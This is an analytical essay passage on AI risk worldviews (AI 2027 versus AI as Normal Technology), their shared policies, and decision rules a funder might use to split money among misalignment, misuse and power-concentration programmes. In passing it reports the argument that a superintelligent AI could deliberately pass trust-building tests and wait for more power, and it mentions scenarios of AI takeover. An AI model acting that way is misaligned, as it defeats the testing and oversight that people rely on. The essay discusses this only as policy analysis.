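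In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades.

| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | Unsolved, and other controls will probably fail against superhuman AI | Unsolved, but deception is an engineering problem and controls outside the model can help |
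| Takeoff speed | Fast once AI automates AI research | Slow, because AI needs feedback from the real world |
| State competence | Governments race by default | Regulation has worked in many industries, though often slowly |
| Misuse potential | Present, but secondary to the plot | Real, but AI also helps defenders |
| Danger put first | Misalignment, with concentrated power close behind | Systemic harms such as inequality, concentrated power and weaker democracy |
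| Main policy | A US–China agreement to slow down (added in 2026) | Resilience, including competition and open models |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that Kokotajlo's median estimate for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and that his *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland's was about two.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. They also argue that organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so an AI that took its orders too literally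 would fail long before it had much power. Their opponents reply that a superintelligent AI could deliberately pass those tests and wait until it had more power.

Neither worldview puts misuse first. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons concern where to defend against misuse more than how many people might try it. An AI that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rather rely on spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff than on the model's refusal. They would deal with biological weapons by controlling dangerous materials and screening orders for them. Such defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

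The two worldviews conflict most directly over who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting it to a few developers might help to contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, restricting it concentrates the market and exposes everyone to flaws in the same few models. Open models would help defenders in that case, although under the superintelligence view, releasing one could mean releasing a system nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policymakers can resolve this conflict by compromise.

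In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan complain that decades of added procedures and opportunities to block action have weakened the American government. This doesn't fit the usual pattern, in which people who are relaxed about the technology also trust the state. An analyst who built a "relaxed" bundle without asking them might easily have included the belief that the state is competent.

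### Policies that survive both

At a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years but found none. Both writing teams then wrote a joint article for the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Nicholas Carlini drafted.

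Much of the agreement is conditional. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do almost everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both also think strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal, but they disagree about whether to expect it.

They agreed on a fairly long list of policies:

- research on alignment, and on controls that would still work if alignment failed
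- no autonomous control by current AIs over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres
- independent audits, public reporting on safety, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers
- more technical expertise in government
- wider use of AI in the economy, which would bring benefits and help defenders prepare
- a watch for any company that tries to automate AI research in secret

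Auditing is useful in both a fast and a slow takeoff, but for different reasons. In a fast takeoff, it might be the only way for outsiders to learn that a company's AI has started to improve itself. In a slow one, it gives regulators the evidence they need to write sensible rules for each industry. A policy that has several independent reasons behind it can still be worth pursuing under a different worldview, even if the ranking of dangers changes.

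Narayanan and Kapoor had already sorted their proposals in a similar way. They put resilience policies into four groups and thought three would help whatever happened with AI. The fourth, which includes open models and a more varied set of regulators, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

The shared policies don't resolve the most consequential disagreement. A funder can pay for auditors without choosing between the worldviews, but can't support both a treaty that restricts advanced AI and a campaign to release it openly.

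Some of the shared forecasts already look too cautious. For example, both sides in the Asterisk article expect that AI will still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the advances in mathematics that changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind in 2026.

The three people who co-wrote both *AI 2027* and the joint article have changed their forecasts, but not the danger they worry about most. When *AI 2027* came out, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025 these had moved to 2030, 2033 and 2035. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier dates in the first quarter of 2026. Changes of two to four years are small compared with the gap between the worldviews, so we can learn little from them about what a bigger change would do.

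On the other side, in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He doubts that self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence. Medical research, for instance, would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. This argument works well for cures but is less convincing for loss of control, because breaking into a computer network doesn't require a clinical trial.

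Agreement between the camps has not been enough to get the policies adopted. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers. Similar proposals keep appearing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan are uncertain how much automated research would speed up AI, but still think some preparation is worthwhile.

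### Varying the political response

Both documents focus more on technology than on what governments will do. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project filled part of that gap with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the law and policy outlet Lawfare, the project uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work in practice.

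The scenario comes with several alternatives. TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, a secondary source, gives them as follows:

| Plan | What happens | The authors' probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI | Not given |
| C | The leader spends some of its lead on safety | Not given |
| D | Everyone races at full speed | 25–50% |
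| S | AI development stops indefinitely | Not given |

The same team, with much the same view of the technology, reaches very different plans when it assumes a different political response, but the dangers stay the same. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A aims to reduce loss of control, concentrated power and mass unemployment, and to give governments more time. A competent response would make all three dangers easier to deal with, so state competence affects which plan is possible much more than which danger matters.

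Assumptions about politics also affect what a grant can achieve. The authors think their recommended plan is much less likely than an all-out race. A funder who takes politics as given would pay for safety measures that a company might adopt while racing. A funder who hopes to change the politics would pay for ways to verify a treaty, even if the two agreed completely about alignment and takeoff speed.

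Alignment difficulty affects the choice between Plan A and Plan S. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader preferred a much longer halt, partly so that people could become more intelligent before building superintelligence, and guessed that the real disagreement was over how hard alignment is. In the same discussion, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Harder alignment also favours stopping in Martin and colleagues' map.

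Another reader raised the possibility that researchers might find a much more efficient way to build AI, which none of the usual bundles includes. Superintelligence might then run on modest hardware, and controls on huge data centres would no longer prevent it. This reader therefore wanted strict limits on sharing AI research. Plan A would instead have companies be open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios. That openness is meant as a safety measure, but it could become a hazard if it helped spread the more efficient method.

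*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a stricter proposal to postpone superintelligence until the world has proper safeguards. The researchers believe that building it with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, but they also consider how governments should respond if the chance were "only" 10%. In their view, a tenfold reduction in the risk would not obviously change the policy. They accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

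Plan A would also do harm if its assumptions about the technology are wrong. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked what would happen if AI turned out to be a normal technology. One pointed out that a slowdown would delay useful inventions for no reason. Another replied that it might still help to prevent extreme concentrations of power, even if there were no risk of an AI takeover.

### Swapping one belief at a time

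Swapping single beliefs between the two worldviews gives some idea of what separates them, and takeoff speed has the biggest effect. If strong AGI arrives and spreads within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework has failed or is no longer useful. If it doesn't, *AI 2027* expects AI to keep behaving much like other technologies. A one-at-a-time test could detect this effect if the analyst tried a fast enough takeoff.

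*AI 2027* comes close to testing alignment difficulty in isolation. Both of its endings involve a fast takeoff, but AI takes over in one and people stay in charge of it in the other, so the main danger changes from misalignment to power concentration. Harder alignment would probably matter less to Narayanan and Kapoor, who already want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and limit what it can do. As on Martin and colleagues' map, difficulty matters much more if events move quickly than if they move slowly. But Daniel Filan's gradual route to human irrelevance suggests this may not always hold.

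Misuse could come first in a bundle that neither document describes. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so misuse can grow quickly even if the economy changes slowly. They rely on resilience to contain it. Resilience requires governments to pass laws, fund defences and coordinate agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt the American government is good at any of these. Someone could share their view of takeoff and their doubts about government but be less hopeful that defenders will keep up. That person would have good reason to put misuse above both misalignment and power concentration.

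In all these comparisons, interaction explains the changes of priority better than correlation does. A funder could use correlation to work out how much weight each combination deserves, but none of these authors gives probabilities for the combinations. Correlation could still decide the overall ranking, as it did in the invented model, though nobody can tell from their published work whether it does.

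Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone held the same four beliefs. Martin and colleagues rank outcomes in a fixed order, with avoiding extinction and avoiding futures full of suffering at the top, so values can't explain why the best strategy changes across their map. Values do help explain why Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions that *AI 2027* supports. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also think that estimates of AI risk are too poorly supported to use in a cost-benefit calculation. They regard a 10% estimate of extinction risk, which is enough for MIRI's researchers to consider a worldwide halt, as just somebody's opinion.

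## How should one choose when the bundles disagree?

A funder who finds both MIRI's position and Kapoor and Narayanan's plausible still needs a rule for spending the budget. Four rules have serious defenders: maximise the expected benefit, minimise the largest regret, give each worldview a share of the budget, or choose an option that does acceptably in every scenario.

A funder can try all four on the three invented bundles from earlier, in which each danger ranks first once. Suppose that spending the whole budget on one programme cuts the probability of its target danger by a tenth in every bundle. The funder can also split the money equally among the three programmes. Suppose for now that a third of the money then buys a third of the effect. The table shows the risk each option removes, in percentage points.

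| Option | Hard and fast | Slow and manageable | Fast with capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 2.42 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| Misuse | 1.92 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Power concentration | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Equal split | 1.48 | 0.055 | 0.205 |

No option is best in every column. This is the usual situation, according to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which considers how even a superintelligent AI would have to choose under uncertainty.

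### Weighting each bundle by its probability

The most familiar rule is to multiply each gain by the probability of its bundle and add the results. If the bundles are equally likely, the misalignment programme has an expected gain of (2.42 + 0.005 + 0.055) / 3, or 0.83 points. The expected gain is 0.72 points for the misuse programme, 0.58 for the equal split and 0.20 for the power concentration programme.

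Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained the case for this rule well in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), then argued for a different one. Investors spread their money because losing all of it would ruin them. A philanthropist who achieves nothing suffers no comparable disaster, and so has less reason to give up expected good for safety. If one worldview's projects look 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it is right justifies backing it.

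In practice, one bundle can dominate the comparison. "Hard and fast" supplies 98% of the misalignment programme's expected gain and 89% of the misuse programme's, so the funder has to care a great deal about that bundle's probability, which is what the camps dispute.

However, the funder doesn't need to know this probability precisely. As before, if the other two bundles are equally likely, misalignment comes first when the probability is above about 15%. Misuse comes first between about 6% and 15%, and power concentration comes first below that. Two people who put the probability at 30% and 80% would therefore choose the same priority for this grant.

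### Minimising the largest regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951, called minimax regret, that needs no probabilities. An option's regret in a bundle is the best gain available there minus the gain from that option. The funder calculates each option's regret in every bundle, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

The misalignment programme has no regret in "Hard and fast", because nothing does better there. Its regret is 0.12 − 0.005 = 0.115 points in "Slow and manageable" and 0.44 − 0.055 = 0.385 in "Fast with capable states", so its largest regret is 0.39. Misalignment is again the best choice, because the largest regret is 0.50 for misuse, 0.94 for the equal split and 2.31 for power concentration, all in "Hard and fast".

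If the funder can divide the money in any proportion, the rule puts about 86% into misalignment and 14% into power concentration, which lowers the largest regret to 0.33. Misuse gets nothing, although it was a close second under both rules.

An older rule, maximin, compares options only by their worst results. Its choice here depends on how the funder measures those results. If the funder measures the risk that each option *removes*, maximin selects the misuse programme, because it removes at least 0.12 points in every bundle. If the funder measures the danger that *remains*, maximin selects the misalignment programme, because "Hard and fast" is by far the most dangerous bundle and that programme helps most there. Regret avoids this problem because it is the same under either measure.

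Climate researchers use minimax regret fairly widely. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the best policy for each of many possible states of the world, tests each policy in all the other states, and chooses the one with the smallest maximum regret. It also tries choosing the policy with the smallest average regret. With equal weights, this gives the same choice as maximizing expected value, because the average of the best achievable results is the same whichever option the funder picks. Savage's rule can give a different choice because it minimizes the maximum regret instead of the average.

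Adding a programme that the funder would reject can also change the rule's choice between the other two, and it is hard to see why it should. Suppose someone proposes a specialised programme that would remove one point of power-concentration risk in "Fast with capable states" and do nothing elsewhere. Its largest regret is 2.42, the highest of any option, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best achievable result in that bundle from 0.44 to 1, which raises the misalignment programme's largest regret to 0.945 and the misuse programme's to 0.88. The rule now ranks misuse first.

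### Scoring each bundle against its own best

"Hard and fast" determines the choice under both rules because its gains are so much larger. Suppose its supporters have exaggerated and all its gains should be a tenth as large. With equal weights, power concentration then has the highest expected gain, at 0.16 points. It also has the smallest maximum regret, at 0.231, slightly below the equal split's 0.235.

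*Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, in the journal Management Science, criticises absolute regret for this sensitivity to scale. It proposes dividing each option's result by the best achievable result, then choosing the option whose worst ratio is highest. The last column below applies this rule to the original bundles.

| Option | Expected gain, equal weights | Largest regret | Worst result as a share of the best achievable |
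|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.83 | 0.39 | 4% |
| Misuse | 0.72 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Power concentration | 0.20 | 2.31 | 5% |
| Equal split | 0.58 | 0.94 | 46% |

The equal split now wins easily. A funder free to choose the proportions could do slightly better by giving about 21% to misalignment, 39% to misuse and 40% to power concentration. That split achieves at least 53% of the best possible result in every bundle. Shrinking "Hard and fast" by a factor of ten would not change any of these percentages.

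The ratio comes with a useful guarantee. The paper is about criteria whose relative importance is unknown, but the mathematics is the same if the criteria are bundles and the weights are their probabilities. An option that achieves at least 46% of the best result in each bundle also has at least 46% of the highest expected gain available, whatever the probabilities are. For the misalignment programme, the guaranteed share is only 4%. The ratio also prevents one worldview from receiving the whole budget just because its stated stakes are higher, which matters if the funder suspects that some of the numbers are inflated.

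However, losing a large percentage of a small benefit is still a small loss. In "Slow and manageable", the misalignment programme falls 96% short of what the funder could have achieved, a loss of only 0.115 points. The equal split's 39% shortfall in "Hard and fast" is 0.94 points, about eight times as much. If a point is worth the same in both worlds, it is strange to treat the first loss as more serious.

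Whether to remove the effect of scale therefore depends on whether the views share a unit and how much the funder trusts the numbers. A funder comparing chickens with people may have no common unit, and dividing by each view's best score avoids inventing one. The three AI bundles share a unit, the probability of a catastrophe, and differ about facts. A funder who believes the numbers should keep the differences in scale. One who thinks the 24.2% misalignment risk in "Hard and fast" could easily be 2% has a good reason to look at the ratios as well, though it would be more direct to adjust the probability itself to reflect that doubt.

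### Giving each worldview a share of the budget

Karnofsky went on to defend worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources, though not necessarily equal shares, behind every worldview the funder finds highly plausible. The case for it depends mainly on strong uncertainty about which worldview is best and strongly diminishing returns to spending on any one of them.

Karnofsky guessed that, past a certain point, giving ten times as much to a cause would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does 5 units of good when spent on the best one and 1 unit when spent on any of the others. At Karnofsky's rate, spending ten such sums on the best worldview achieves 10 units, while spending one on each achieves 5 + 9 = 14. Even a funder who cares only about expected value should therefore diversify in this case.

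The worked example has so far assumed no diminishing returns, which is why the equal split did badly on expected value. If Karnofsky's guess applied to all three programmes, a third of the budget would achieve about 72% of what the whole budget could. The equal split's expected gain would rise from 0.58 to 1.25 points, well above the 0.83 from spending everything on misalignment. The equal split has the higher expected gain as long as a third of the budget achieves more than about 47% of the full effect.

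The funder could still improve on the equal split by moving money until the last dollar achieves the same in each programme. This would put roughly 51% into misalignment, 42% into misuse and 7% into power concentration, with an expected gain of 1.32.

Funders can't easily predict how quickly returns will diminish. In 2016, Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in an area such as AI risk, and that each dollar far beyond that would achieve much less. Coefficient Giving now gives far more than that and still reports a growing supply of compelling projects. Karnofsky also limited the advice to large funders. Someone giving even $100,000 a year won't exhaust the good opportunities in one area, so returns won't diminish enough to matter.

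Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a newer explainer based partly on Karnofsky's article, gives more weight to moral disagreement than to diminishing returns, previously the organisation's main argument. It holds that some worldviews have no shared scale of value. The organisation therefore generally sets each worldview's share of funding by how credible it seems overall, and accepts that the result won't maximise any single standard. But misalignment, misuse and power concentration all fall within just one of its four worldviews, reducing catastrophic risk, so the moral argument gives little guidance on how to divide money among them.

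In a 2018 update on its priorities, Open Philanthropy distinguished between treating worldviews as "agents" with different goals, who each deserve a fair share, and treating them as different empirical beliefs, which can have probabilities. It called dividing money equally between two worldviews "a blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty", though a useful starting point. Takeoff speed and state competence are matters of fact, so AI bundles are mostly empirical beliefs. Values still matter when the funder asks whether a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as extinction. That question does not arise in the worked example, which treats all catastrophes as equally bad.

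The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a different way to divide money among viewpoints. The fund had a main track and separate tracks for "freedom" and "fairness" in 2025, when Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn financed its grants. It expected to give out the most money in the main track, $6–12 million, because it hoped those grants would support both values and many more. For 2026 it raised that range to $10–20 million, according to an announcement reposted by Granted AI.

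The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* describes a process in which advisers state how valuable extra money for each applicant would be as its grant grows. The funder similarly states how valuable it is to defer further to each adviser, instead of simply giving each one a fixed sum. This builds diminishing returns into the process, but about 86% of the money still went to one cause, AI, by the count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

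A serious problem with budget shares is that one share can undo the work of another. For example, one share might fund a campaign for a restrictive treaty while another funds a campaign for open release. Suppose each campaign gives its own side 3 points and takes 2 points from the other, so each side ends up with 1. If both sides instead ran milder projects that gave them 2 points each and did the other side no harm, each would end up with 2.

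Open Philanthropy suggests imagining the deals the worldviews would make with each other. These two should agree to the milder projects. The funder has to look for such deals deliberately, because a team that judges grants only by its own worldview has no reason to notice the damage to another.

### Doing acceptably in every scenario

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses scenario discovery to find where a plan fails. Analysts then revise the plan, often by adding signposts to watch for and actions to take if they appear. They aim for a plan that performs well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures, even if it is the best in none. In an early application to climate policy, Lempert's group compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies, both and neither in 1,611 simulated futures, and found that using both was the most robust.

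Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that this family of methods could also repair the "fractured conversations" among experts, decision-makers and the public. People who can't agree on the probability of a fast takeoff might still agree on what to do about it.

Somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable, though, and standards that aren't obviously unreasonable can favour different options. A common version of the rule sets a limit on regret and picks the option that stays within it in the most futures. In the worked example, a limit of 0.1 points favours power concentration, which passes in two bundles while every other option passes in one. With a limit of 0.5 points, misalignment and misuse both pass in all three. If the funder instead requires at least 40% of the best achievable result, only the equal split passes in all three.

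Recent work on AI often appeals to robustness without calculating it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the organisation is spreading its bets on AI and supporting work that seems "robustly good across many different futures". A forum thread, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, goes further and proposes shared software that AI governance think tanks could use to test policies in thousands of scenarios.

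In their RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep its long-term options open. They recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win a race to AGI or slow progress. This could work well in many futures, but a strategy that is robust to rivalry between states can still be fragile if alignment is hard. In "Hard and fast", a large part of the danger is the lack of time to correct misaligned systems, and a strategy that leaves the pace alone would do little about that.

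The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a forum in the US Capitol that looked for "no-regrets" actions against misuse, proliferation and loss of control. In Savage's sense, a no-regrets action would have to be the best available in every bundle, and no option in the worked example is. People usually mean only that the action would be worth taking in any plausible future. Every option in the example meets that weaker standard, because each removes some risk in every bundle. The standard can rule out harmful policies, but it doesn't help a funder choose between good ones.

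Robust options may also be too weak for the future that matters most. The equal split does tolerably everywhere, but in "Hard and fast" it gives up nearly a point of risk reduction. It would do worse if the work needed a minimum scale, because a third of the money needed to verify a treaty might achieve nothing.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a more philosophical objection by asking whether looking for robust options seems sensible only because we are tacitly relying on probabilities. An option that works in many futures sounds good partly because we assume that one of those futures will probably happen. If the few futures where it fails had nearly all the probability, its success in the others would give us little reason to choose it.

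Minimax regret has a similar problem. Suppose a critic adds a fourth bundle, in which a power grab has a 30% chance and the other two dangers have 1% each. The misalignment programme's largest regret rises to 2.9 points, and the equal split now has the smallest maximum regret, at 1.93. This happens even if the funder thinks the new bundle has one chance in a thousand. Leaving the bundle out because it is so improbable requires a judgement about its probability, and expected value at least makes that judgement explicit. For AI bundles that disagree about facts, rough probabilities combined with diminishing returns seem the best starting point, and the other rules are useful for finding out how badly the choice could go wrong.

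### Tractability

All these comparisons assume that each programme cuts its risk by 10%, but fairly small differences in tractability would change the order. With equal weights, misuse has the higher expected gain if its programme cuts the risk by 11.5% instead. Power concentration would need a cut of about 42%.

Tractability may also vary between bundles. Misalignment does the most harm in the "hard and fast" bundle, but alignment is also hardest there, so money could help least. If the programme cut misalignment risk by less than about 8.7% in that bundle, misuse would come first overall. An analyst who applies one success rate to every bundle will miss this possibility.

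Estimates of tractability can change quickly. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving concluded that more capable AI had made experimental safety research more tractable, and that the main shortages were now money and talent. It more than tripled its technical safety grants, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Greater tractability can justify such an increase even if the danger has not grown as much.

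### Waiting and switching

An unsure funder can also wait for better evidence. If the funder could learn for certain which bundle was true before spending anything, the expected gain would be 0.99 points, the average of the best results under each bundle. That is 0.17 more than the misalignment programme achieves now.

But waiting reduces the gain, mostly in "Hard and fast", where there is least time. Even if a delay lost nothing in the other bundles and the evidence was perfect, waiting would be worthwhile only if at least 79% of the gain in "Hard and fast" remained. This is a reason to start with work that would soon be too late, and switch if takeoff turns out to be slow.

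Switching is easier for a funder who has prepared for it. In 2019, Coefficient Giving first gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. A funder who made similar small investments in biosecurity and in safeguards against coups would have people ready to use a larger budget if the evidence changed.

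Regulators face the same choice. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving them the resources to act early and expand their response, along with rules that adapt quickly as conditions change. Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be adjusted in this way.

Frequent changes also disrupt the work of specialist staff and grantees, who need stable budgets, so Open Philanthropy planned to spread major changes, particularly cuts, over several years. That would be sensible in "Slow and manageable", but a takeoff lasting months would be over before the new budget took effect. Coefficient Giving now has a team preparing projects that would be useful if timelines are short.
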